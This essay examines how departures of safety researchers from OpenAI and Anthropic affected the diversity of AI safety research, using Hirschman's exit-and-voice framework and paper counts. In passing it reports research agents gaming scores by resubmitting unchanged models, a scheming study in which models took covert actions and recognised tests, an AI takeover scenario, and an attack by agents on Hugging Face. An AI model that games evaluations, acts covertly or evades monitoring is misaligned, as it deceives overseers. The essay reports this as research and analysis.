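To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people closed 20 percent. But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. People would probably do much better if they also had 150 attempts, and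 Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct. The difference in cost is clearer, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

An early trial came closer to what Sutskever and Leike had proposed in 2023, with one model helping to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. After Sonnet had worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts, this version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training. Sonnet's best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. This is impressive, though the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet had been trying to fix.

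The researchers caught less cheating than in April, so it may have been rarer. They flagged and excluded 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described another agent, which also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

The two larger studies had different results on whether variety helps. In the April study, agents that each started from a different research direction improved faster and reached higher final scores than agents left to choose their own, which soon crowded into a few approaches. In the August study, giving five agents different human ideas to start from made no difference. Neither result applies easily to rival laboratories, because the agents all pursued the same score and laboratories often disagree about what to measure.

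It is also unclear how much these results support the agenda itself. Chen and colleagues deliberately picked problems that have benchmarks and contrasted them with scalable oversight, where success is much harder to measure. The Superalignment team was set up to work on the harder kind of problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of undetected errors, which even honest agents could make, and developers would then go ahead with false confidence.

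Wen and colleagues answer that if researchers solved weak-to-strong supervision in general, they could use the solution to train agents on problems that have no score. That condition is the most important one in the program, and the failure of one of their best methods at production scale suggests that a general solution is still some way off.

Better models may have contributed more to these results than Leike's change of employer. Agents of this quality did not exist in 2024, and OpenAI has since built very capable agents of its own. The published experiments were also cheap by a large laboratory's standards, and an $18,000 project does not show whether his team now gets the computing power it lacked at OpenAI.

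### Others who left OpenAI

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was due to take over Leike's responsibilities, according to a Verge report relayed by TechYes. Less than three months later, he left for Anthropic too. He said publicly that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support, because OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment research.

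That is hard to reconcile with Leike's account. OpenAI may have become more generous after the resignations in May, or Schulman may have been more tactful. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months and joined Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Murati, who had taken part in refusing the Superalignment team's requests. In September 2026, Patel (2026) introduced him in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* as one of several researchers at "openish companies". The move to Anthropic gave Schulman a chance to do technical work himself, but his short stay makes the move weak evidence of a lasting commitment to that company's agenda.

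Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and product, and that its business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever could now run a laboratory with no chatbot to sell and no product team competing for chips, which he could not do at OpenAI. The founders presented a new way to finance the work but said very little about their research methods, so the announcement did not show that they had a new agenda.

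Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in the spring of 2024, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", as Kahn reported. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how that development might go wrong. Outside OpenAI he could publish such forecasts without the company's approval and criticize it openly. Journalists still consult him. In *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, Huo (2026) includes his explanation of how AI might take over, in which systems have enough control of data centers, factories and weapons that people could not recover from losing control of them.

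Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. He wrote that he wanted more freedom to publish, more independence and more time for problems that affect the whole industry. He later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, which would be difficult to do credibly as an employee of one.

Kokotajlo and Brundage gave up access to unreleased models and to the people who make decisions about them. Their work needed little computing power, though, so they lost less by leaving than Leike would have lost by leaving to work alone. In Hirschman's terms, they used exit to gain a kind of voice they did not have as employees. That voice has been useful to public debate but has not given the field another technical method for making AI safe.

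### Movement between laboratories

A few prominent departures are a poor guide to how people move in general. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, reported in 2025 that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. That figure covers engineers of all kinds, many of whom may have moved for pay, products or a rising share price. It does not show how many were safety researchers or how many disagreed about a research agenda.

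Safety staff have moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Leike's team at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Her previous work was not closely related to superintelligence, so she may have broadened what the team works on. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that he wrote on taking the job that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". He evidently thought that someone with those worries could do useful work at OpenAI, though Leike had given up on doing so two years earlier.

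Others have stopped looking for a better lab. Jacob Coxon trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and said that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Huo. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards. In his resignation essay, quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the companies needed a different culture as well as new rules.

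Changing employers can resolve a disagreement only if the new employer differs on the point in dispute. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities, and Anthropic offered to fund the work he thought OpenAI had neglected. Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and he came to object to both companies.

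## What happens to the organization that is left

A departure also changes the organization left behind, because the person who left no longer takes part in its arguments. Hirschman expected the people who stay to be less able to press for change. But a departure, or the threat of one, can make leaders listen to objections they had been ignoring.

### How an organization becomes more uniform

Hirschman gave the example of a town where the public schools get worse and there are private schools nearby. The parents who care most about education move their children first. They are also the parents who would have gone to meetings and pressed the head teacher for changes, so the public schools lose their most effective critics just when they need them. Without the private schools, these parents would have had to stay and complain. Hirschman also thought that some managers would be glad to see their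 critics go.

The researchers with the best outside offers are often those whose objections have the most influence inside a laboratory, so their departure can leave colleagues who share their concerns with less influence. The Superalignment team's trouble getting computing power after Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work fits this pattern.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a second mechanism in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People apply to organizations whose goals and character appeal to them (attraction). Organizations hire the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). Over the years the staff become more alike, even if nobody intends it. Schneider thought this makes cooperation easier but can leave an organization too uniform to adapt when its circumstances change.

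The two mechanisms can operate separately. An organization can lose its boldest critics and still employ many people who quietly disagree. Its views can also become uniform because people who never complained have left.

Klepper and Thompson's model shows how one departure can cause another. Suppose five equally influential members have guesses of 0, 0, 0, 4 and 5, and k, the cost of leaving, is 9. The strategy is their average, 1.8. The member at 5 is 3.2 away from the strategy, and the square of that gap, 10.24, is more than k, so that member leaves. The average of the other four is 1, which raises the squared gap of the member at 4 from 4.84 to 9, equal to k, so that member leaves too. The three remaining members all guess 0, so the strategy becomes 0 and nobody disagrees with it.

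A threat to leave can move the organization towards the dissenters, even though their departure would move it away from them. In the same example, if the leaders had seen the first departure coming, they could have moved the strategy to 2.5. The largest squared gap would then have been 6.25, and all five would have stayed.

OpenAI's leaders have responded to employees' threats to leave at least twice. They dropped the 2017 plan to sell AGI to the nuclear powers after several employees talked about leaving. In November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board that had fired Sam Altman resigned, and he was back within days. The second threat worked because so many people made it. A few researchers who dislike the safety agenda don't have comparable leverage unless they would be very hard to replace.

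A departure can also affect the people who stay by showing them how seriously a colleague took the problem. Hirschman gave this effect more weight after 1989, when the flight of thousands of East Germans helped set off mass protests by those who stayed.

### What happened to parent firms in industry

Economists have measured how departures affect firms' inventions, which is easier than measuring how they affect firms' opinions. In *Born Different*, Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025) used American patent records from 1976 to 2006 to follow inventors between firms. They counted a new firm as a spin-off if an inventor on its earliest patent applications had previously patented elsewhere. That definition covers early technical staff as well as founders.

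They compared 4,393 firms that had each lost inventors only once. In 34 percent of them the departure led to a spin-off, and in the rest the inventor went to an established company. The main measure was a firm's new patents each year, weighted by how often later patents cited them, as a fraction of its existing stock. The two groups had followed similar paths before the departures. In the year after, this measure fell by about 8 percent at the parents of spin-offs relative to the other group. It stayed about 5 percent lower for several years and was back to normal by the fifth. The chance that a parent would improve its technological lead fell by about 15 percent in the first few years and then also recovered.

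Both groups had lost an inventor, so the 8 percent is the extra effect of a departure that creates a new firm. Anthropic's founding was such a departure, but Jan Leike joined an established company when he moved to Anthropic in 2024, and the study does not show how much a move like his harms the former employer. The study also excluded firms with more than one departure that created a new firm, and OpenAI has had many.

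The evidence from hard disk makers is more encouraging. McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee (2009), in *A Good Riddance?*, found that having a spin-off was, on the whole, good for a parent's technological performance. Parents of technologically sophisticated spin-offs did worse at first but eventually did better than firms that had produced none. Both effects were larger when the spin-off was more successful. The researchers suggest that a spin-off can jolt an organization out of habits that no longer suit its market. They also think a successful spin-off helps the parent recruit by giving it a reputation as a good place for ambitious people to start.

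The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they use different comparisons. McKendrick and his colleagues compared parent firms with firms that had no spin-offs. Klepper and Thompson found that better firms tend to produce more spin-offs, so some of the parents' later success may have had little to do with the departures. Baslandze and Vardishvili's comparison deals with this problem better, but it shows a return to normal and no later gain.

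Neither study measured whether the people who stayed thought alike. A firm whose dissenters have left might patent faster for a while because its engineers spend less time arguing. The industrial evidence suggests that the firm temporarily loses output and perhaps benefits later, but it is only indirect evidence about conformity.

Research on spin-offs supports Hirschman's premise that exit is easy for these laboratories' staff. Baslandze and Vardishvili found fewer spin-offs in American states that more strictly enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from leaving to compete with their employer. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce them.

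### OpenAI's safety research after the departures

OpenAI almost immediately began to replace the people it had lost. Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in early 2021, within weeks of the announcement that Dario Amodei was leaving. OpenAI later set up the Superalignment team, which suggests that it had not lost all interest in long-term safety.

Yet Leike complained in 2024, much as Amodei had in 2020, that OpenAI gave too much weight to products. The company had hired new safety staff without changing the priorities that had driven the earlier group away. Schneider's account would predict this if people who dislike the commercial direction keep leaving, but it would also happen if investors and competitors were pushing OpenAI toward products regardless of who worked there.

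Counting publications is one way to look for a decline. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind listed since 2023. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety, and Finke fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's publications over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

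The data are too thin to isolate the effect of either round of departures. OpenAI's posts average about six a year, so reclassifying a single post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. A share can also rise because a company publishes less of its other work. Readers of the forum version of Finke's analysis objected that laboratories keep most of their research on improving language models secret. One noticed that the count had missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's alignment blog, and Finke agreed that a second version should add them. The omission may explain part of the fall at Anthropic. Still, the count makes it unlikely that OpenAI largely stopped publishing safety research after its critics left.

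OpenAI's teams have been less stable than its output. In September 2024, four months after breaking up the Superalignment team, the company created a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in 2026 that the company had closed this team too and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist". The closure probably removed a place where employees could ask whether the company was keeping to its mission, a loss that matters more for employees' voice within the company than for technical research.

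Technical work continued in a different form. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deception, published a study of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers wrote a short set of rules against covert action and trained two OpenAI models to reason about them before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which may account for part of the improvement.

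This was serious research on a danger that the Superalignment team had also worried about, but it dealt with models OpenAI had already built. It therefore fits the "tight feedback loop" that Altman and Greg Brockman had called for when Leike left. Overall, the evidence suggests that OpenAI's safety research changed more than it shrank. The company rebuilt its capacity by hiring and working with outsiders, and moved its research closer to current products.

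It is much harder to tell whether the departures caused that change, because we can't observe what OpenAI would have done had its dissenters stayed. The company also grew enormously in these years and its models became more dangerous, which would have increased safety work even if nobody had left. Suppose safety's share of research rose by 10 percentage points at OpenAI and by 15 at an otherwise similar laboratory that had lost nobody. The departures could then have reduced OpenAI's increase by 5 points, even though its safety work was growing. DeepMind is the closest match to such a laboratory in Finke's data, but its list begins only in 2023 and includes much research in other sciences.

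### When the critics do not choose to leave

OpenAI has recently lost researchers through firings as well as resignations. In early October 2026 it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni had worked on the scheming study while at Apollo, so he was one of the outsiders who had helped OpenAI rebuild.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and the researchers said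 he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI has not described the violations in enough detail for outsiders to judge. The researchers may have broken a rule, and that rule may have made it hard to do their jobs. Their colleagues can become more careful without knowing which side is right. The three wrote that communications about the firings had already chilled a culture of open disagreement about safety.

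That culture did exist, at least until September. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a September 11 post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The day before, Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. If OpenAI had wanted only agreement, it would probably have stopped them sooner.

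Hirschman's argument does not cover this case, because these researchers had chosen voice, his term for objecting from within. If others conclude that speaking up is dangerous, OpenAI's staff may appear to outsiders to agree while disagreeing as much as before. Leaders would then lose the criticism without gaining the easier cooperation that Schneider expected from people who actually think alike.

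### Whether Anthropic repeats the pattern

Roger Borovoy, general counsel of Intel, which had come out of Fairchild Semiconductor, gave this advice for a successful spin-off: "Don't let your employees do to you what you did to your former boss." Baslandze and Vardishvili, who quote him, found in their patent data that the average spin-off produced 0.3 spin-offs of its own, compared with 0.1 for other new firms. Spin-offs also filed nearly three times as many patents, so much of that gap may reflect their larger size.

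Jacob Coxon, Anthropic's best-known dissenter so far, resigned in September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He did not found a new organization. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not claim it was fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own to develop such systems.

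Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He feared it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. This makes his warning more credible, since he no longer gains if Anthropic's valuation rises, although he still held equity in OpenAI. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasted him with people who had left earlier, most of whom had supposedly cashed out first. NDTV relied on reporting by Mills, who had written only that their stock had "presumably" vested.

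Coxon's departure within months fits what Schneider meant by attrition, in which people who fit poorly leave, but his views on the danger did not set him apart. Evan Hubinger, the former MIRI researcher who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that people had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time senior staff who were staying had endorsed the warning.

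Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree mainly about whether someone with those fears should help to build the models. People who think a careful company at the frontier is better than none will apply to Anthropic and stay, while people who reject that argument will avoid the company or leave. Anthropic's staff could therefore come to almost all agree on this question while still arguing about nearly everything else. That would be awkward, because the company's whole research strategy depends on the answer.

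thezvi, who considers Anthropic's safety culture better than OpenAI's, describes another shared assumption. In his recent conversations with staff, he found that many expected to muddle through because Anthropic was better run than its rivals. This is one critic's impression, and Hubinger's post shows that at least one senior researcher is far less confident.

Later in 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens had already moved, mostly from teams that train and run the models. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and he did not attribute it to Coxon or anyone else who had left. Anthropic had plenty of other reasons to act after months of security incidents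 across the industry and a federal investigation, so the delay is only weak evidence that departures make leaders listen.

The transfers also show why the amount of safety work is a poor measure of variety of opinion, because a hundred engineers can greatly strengthen a laboratory's security without any of them doubting its research agenda.

### Speaking across company lines

Staff at rival companies have also spoken out together without leaving. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, they published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort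 to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

An early copy of the letter had 1,171 signatures. According to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, the signatories came from nearly a dozen companies. They included people on both sides of OpenAI's splits. Amodei and Leike signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines.

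In Hirschman's example, parents who move their children out of a public school stop influencing it. AI researchers who change employers can still join their former colleagues in asking governments to act, so exit reduced voice in the field less than his argument suggests. A joint letter also suits a request to slow down. An employee who asks one company to slow down will hear that a competitor would go ahead anyway, but that answer has less force when the request is to restrain every company at once.

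The open letter from frontier lab employees is weaker evidence of dissent than its number of signatures implies. The headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstates what the signatories asked for. They wanted tools for slowing down, and someone who thought it too early to use those tools could still sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises this as skillful drafting and notes that the signatories also avoided spelling out the worst risks. These choices helped them gather signatures but made the signatures less informative about what each person believed.

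Signing the letter also didn't require much courage at Anthropic, where the chief executive signed it, or at OpenAI, where the chief scientist did. Both companies publicly supported its aim. Employees who agree with their leaders about government policy are not dissenting, even if they are frightened. But the letter does show that many people with serious worries still worked at these companies after years of prominent resignations.

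The personal comments are more revealing, because people wrote them in their own words. The same early copy had 76 of them, or about one for every 15 signatures. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. Schulman wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which is a bigger demand on employers than the one in the letter.

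The signatories did not address which safety research the companies should fund. A researcher who thought their employer had chosen the wrong agenda could sign alongside the manager who chose it, and their disagreement would remain unresolved.

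## How diverse the field's research is, and how much of that came from departures

Departures make the field's research more diverse only if the field ends up doing work it would not otherwise have done. Measuring diversity requires little more than arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on how the research is categorized. Working out how much of the diversity came from departures is harder, because nobody knows what the people who left would have done had they stayed.

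### Counting approaches

A plain list of research agendas is a poor measure of variety, because an agenda with two researchers counts for as much as one with two hundred. The effective number of approaches corrects for this:

N = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is one approach's share of the research. If five approaches have equal shares of 0.2, the squares add up to 0.2 and N is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. If one approach has 90 percent of the research and another has 10 percent, N is 1 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, so the field is only slightly more varied than if everyone took the same approach. Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. It is partly named after Albert Hirschman, who worked on measures of concentration in the 1940s, long before he wrote about exit and voice.

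Suppose the field consists of two laboratories of equal size, one working only on scalable oversight and the other only on interpretability. Each laboratory has an N of 1, but the field has an N of 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25), which is 2. If both laboratories instead split their research evenly between the two agendas, each has an N of 2, and so does the field. By this measure, a field of specialized laboratories can be as diverse as a field of general ones. But if both specialized laboratories work on scalable oversight, the field's N falls to 1.

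The ten-person laboratory described earlier, which gave all its resources to the agenda that seven of its researchers preferred, has an N of 1. If the other three leave and find funding, the field's N rises to 1 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 1.7. The laboratory could have reached the same figure without losing anyone by giving the three dissenters 30% of its resources. On this measure, leaving can match internal tolerance but has no advantage over it.

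N depends only on how much of each kind of research people do, not on who employs them. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic changed N only if it changed how much of his kind of research the two companies did in total. The formula also treats every pair of approaches as equally different, although debate and weak-to-strong generalization have far more in common than interpretability and agent foundations do.

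### What the leading companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. That period began about a year after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and ended two months after Leike left, so the count mostly covers research from before his departure.

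Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites for papers, and also looked for preprints that had relevant words in the title and a first author who worked at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and put each in the best-fitting category. Methods for improving human feedback accounted for 31 papers (39 percent) and interpretability for 19 (24 percent). Ten papers were on robustness, which means making systems behave acceptably on unusual inputs, and nine were on testing models for dangerous properties. The other 11 papers fell into five smaller categories. These numbers give an N of about 4.2, less than half of the nine categories that had any papers.

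The largest category is very broad. It includes the ordinary feedback training that makes chatbots helpful, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, debate, and OpenAI's experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. A laboratory could replace one of these methods with another without changing N.

The researchers also asked how each kind of research helps a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with all three, because it makes chatbots less likely to offend people or produce illegal content, and much better at doing what users ask. Even so, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on feedback methods that bring quick benefits and to neglect speculative ones such as debate. That is discouraging for scalable oversight, which relies on the speculative methods.

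They expected companies to have little reason to work on three other subjects:

- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior. This research could alarm the public or encourage regulation, and a company that knew about a fault might be more likely to be found negligent later.
- Multi-agent safety deals with harm that arises when several AI systems interact. Nobody may be able to tell which company is to blame, so each has less reason to prevent it.
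- Safety by design looks for alternatives to today's way of building AI that would be safer from the start, and includes agent foundations. It is unlikely to improve current products, and the first systems it produced might be less capable than their rivals.

Delaney and colleagues concluded that these subjects might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

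Their analysis also suggests that founding more AI companies is an unreliable way to get more approaches. A company that splits from another and sells the same kind of product will have most of the same reasons to work on human feedback. Its founders may have different values, but Delaney and colleagues deliberately left values out of the analysis. They could not tell how a general wish to reduce large risks would affect a company's choice between research categories, and they thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

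### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI differed

Interpretability is the most likely example of a difference between companies that commercial incentives do not explain. It does little for a company's reputation with customers, although it can attract technical staff. Yet Anthropic produced 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its interest may come from its particular "values and history".

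The count is somewhat uncertain because Delaney and colleagues count 17 papers in the category when they give Anthropic's share but 19 everywhere else. If the total is 19, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published seven between them, so Anthropic published more than OpenAI even if OpenAI wrote all seven.

That does not quite prove that Anthropic devoted a larger share of its effort to interpretability. If OpenAI had published half as many safety papers as Anthropic overall, its seven interpretability papers would have been a slightly larger share of its total than Anthropic's 12 were of Anthropic's. The study also counts a paper by two people the same as one by twenty.

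Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on LessWrong. Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied there with three Google DeepMind papers that the study had missed, two blog posts that he thought comparable to Anthropic updates it had counted, and two more papers that would qualify if interpretability were defined as loosely as human feedback. Adding all seven would reduce Anthropic's share of the interpretability category from 63 percent to 46 percent. Oscar Delaney replied that his team had let each company decide what to call a paper. This rule is consistent, but it favors companies that apply the label more broadly.

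Conmy's corrections narrow the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind but don't improve OpenAI's position. Stein-Perlman also compiled a *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* and hoped to have researchers score the papers for quality, but he gave up largely because he expected scorers to be hard to find. He thought a small laboratory deserved more credit than a large one for the same amount of research. Without adjustments for size and quality, the evidence supports only the conclusion that Anthropic probably put more emphasis on interpretability than OpenAI did in these years.

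The companies still emphasize different techniques. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, summarizes their research plans as of June 2026. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei wants interpretability tools to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and Sam Bowman, who led the 2022 experiment on scalable oversight, favors "bumpers" (continuous testing and several overlapping safeguards).

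OpenAI gives more attention to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Its researchers hope to catch bad intentions by reading this text, so they try to avoid training that would teach models to hide their reasoning. OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training. It said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

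Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up its ambition to reverse-engineer neural networks. It now prefers methods that are useful even when researchers understand a network only partly, and it measures progress on specific tasks.

If the three companies did equal amounts of work, each only on its characteristic technique, their combined N would be close to 3. But an agent foundations researcher might put all three in a single category, making N 1, because each company trains a large neural network and then looks for signs of trouble in it. Some of the index's reviewers raised a related objection to interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring, that "detection is not prevention". Anthropic and OpenAI differ in the methods they emphasize, but much less in their view of what would make AI safe, and a shared view of that kind defines a research agenda.

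### Conference papers up to 2026

A broader count from 2026 covers the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 to classify 2,328 as AI safety and sort those into 17 categories. Interpretability was the largest with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses; 286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164). No other category had more than 55. Agent foundations had 27, just over 1 percent of the safety papers.

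These papers have an N of about 6.1. This doesn't show that AI safety research became more varied between the 2024 study and this one, because the two counts overlap in time and use different categories, and one covers three companies while the other covers anyone who got a paper into a conference.

The choice of categories could explain the whole difference. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards all deal largely with people trying to make a model misbehave. Combining them into one category lowers N from 6.1 to 4.2, the same as in the company study.

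Splitting a category, by contrast, raises N. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) divides mechanistic interpretability into ten subtopics, with counts from 23 for visualizing neurons to 119 for automated interpretability. The subtopics have an N of 7.8, so interpretability alone looks more varied than all the conference papers combined. If the 657 conference papers on interpretability divided in the same proportions, N for the whole set would rise to about 10.6.

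The size of the field also depends on what counts as AI safety. ETO, a group that tracks scientific publications, estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that researchers released about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022. Its broad definition included subjects such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias. The conference count found 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. Some of the gap comes from counting only three conferences, but much of it must come from the definition.

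An N is therefore only useful for comparing research sorted in the same way, and even then it depends on which publications are included. Much AI safety research appears only as preprints, blog posts, workshop papers or forum discussions, which the conference count leaves out. Some approaches may therefore be larger than they look in that count, which has only nine papers on control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it has bad intentions) and five on model organisms.

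The omission probably makes the field look less varied than it is, because researchers in small or unconventional areas have less to gain from conference papers. If agent foundations had ten times as many publications as the count shows and nothing else changed, N would be 6.9 instead of 6.1. But the large areas also produce many preprints and blog posts, and if the count misses the same share of work in every area, including the missing work would not change N.

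Another weakness of N is that it changes little when a small approach disappears, because squaring the shares gives small approaches very little weight. If every conference paper on agent foundations disappeared, N would fall only from 6.10 to 5.97, although the field would have lost one of its most distinctive lines of research. MIRI's closure of its Agent Foundations team could therefore have seriously damaged pluralism without visibly changing N.

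### Newcomers and leavers

The number of AI safety papers at the three conferences grew from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent to 8.3 percent. People moving between a few organizations could not have produced that much growth.

The compilers of the count also searched the papers for ties to a list of safety organizations, large AI companies, training programs and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could retrieve had one, or about 16 percent. They estimated that they had missed about a tenth of the ties to organizations, and counting those would raise the figure to roughly 17 percent. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no visible connection to the organizations that leavers founded, joined or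 left.

Newcomers do not necessarily make research more varied. If another thousand people each published a conference paper on interpretability, N would fall from 6.1 to about 3.5. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability suits universities well, since researchers can improve its methods without access to the largest models and publish the results easily. An agenda that needs few resources is easy for outsiders to start on, as well as for researchers who leave an organization to pursue it.

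Some evidence suggests that the field's research has become more varied as the field has grown. Adversarial robustness was the largest category in 2020–2022, before interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on dangerous capabilities, scheming and monitoring has grown from almost nothing to 142 papers over the whole period. Without those three categories, N would be about 5.4. The published totals do not show how many of these papers came from newcomers, but they are consistent with new people bringing new subjects.

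Universities also study problems that companies neglect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. It found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while work on ethics and bias now came mainly from universities. In a wider set of papers on generative AI, it counted 53 university papers on misinformation and 8 from companies, after adjusting for each institution's share of the authors. Universities published only a little over twice as many papers overall.

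People disagree about whether this counts as variety within AI safety. Strauss and colleagues blame companies' neglect of everyday harms partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy that emphasizes unlikely but catastrophic risks. Many of the people in this history would reply that catastrophic risk is the reason their field exists. Much of what universities add falls outside the field if it is defined by catastrophic risk. Under a broader definition that includes everyday harms, Anthropic and OpenAI start to look like variants of the same approach.

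Departures have probably affected particular approaches more than the volume of research. The most prominent example is Anthropic's interpretability work, which its staff had begun at OpenAI. If Anthropic's 12 interpretability papers had been written at OpenAI instead, N for the 2024 company study would still be 4.2. If OpenAI had moved those researchers to human feedback, the study would have found 43 papers on that subject and 7 on interpretability, and N would have been about 3.0. The split could therefore have added anything from zero to more than one approach to this count. OpenAI had supported their research before 2021, which suggests it might have continued to, though probably on a smaller scale than a laboratory whose leaders favored the work.

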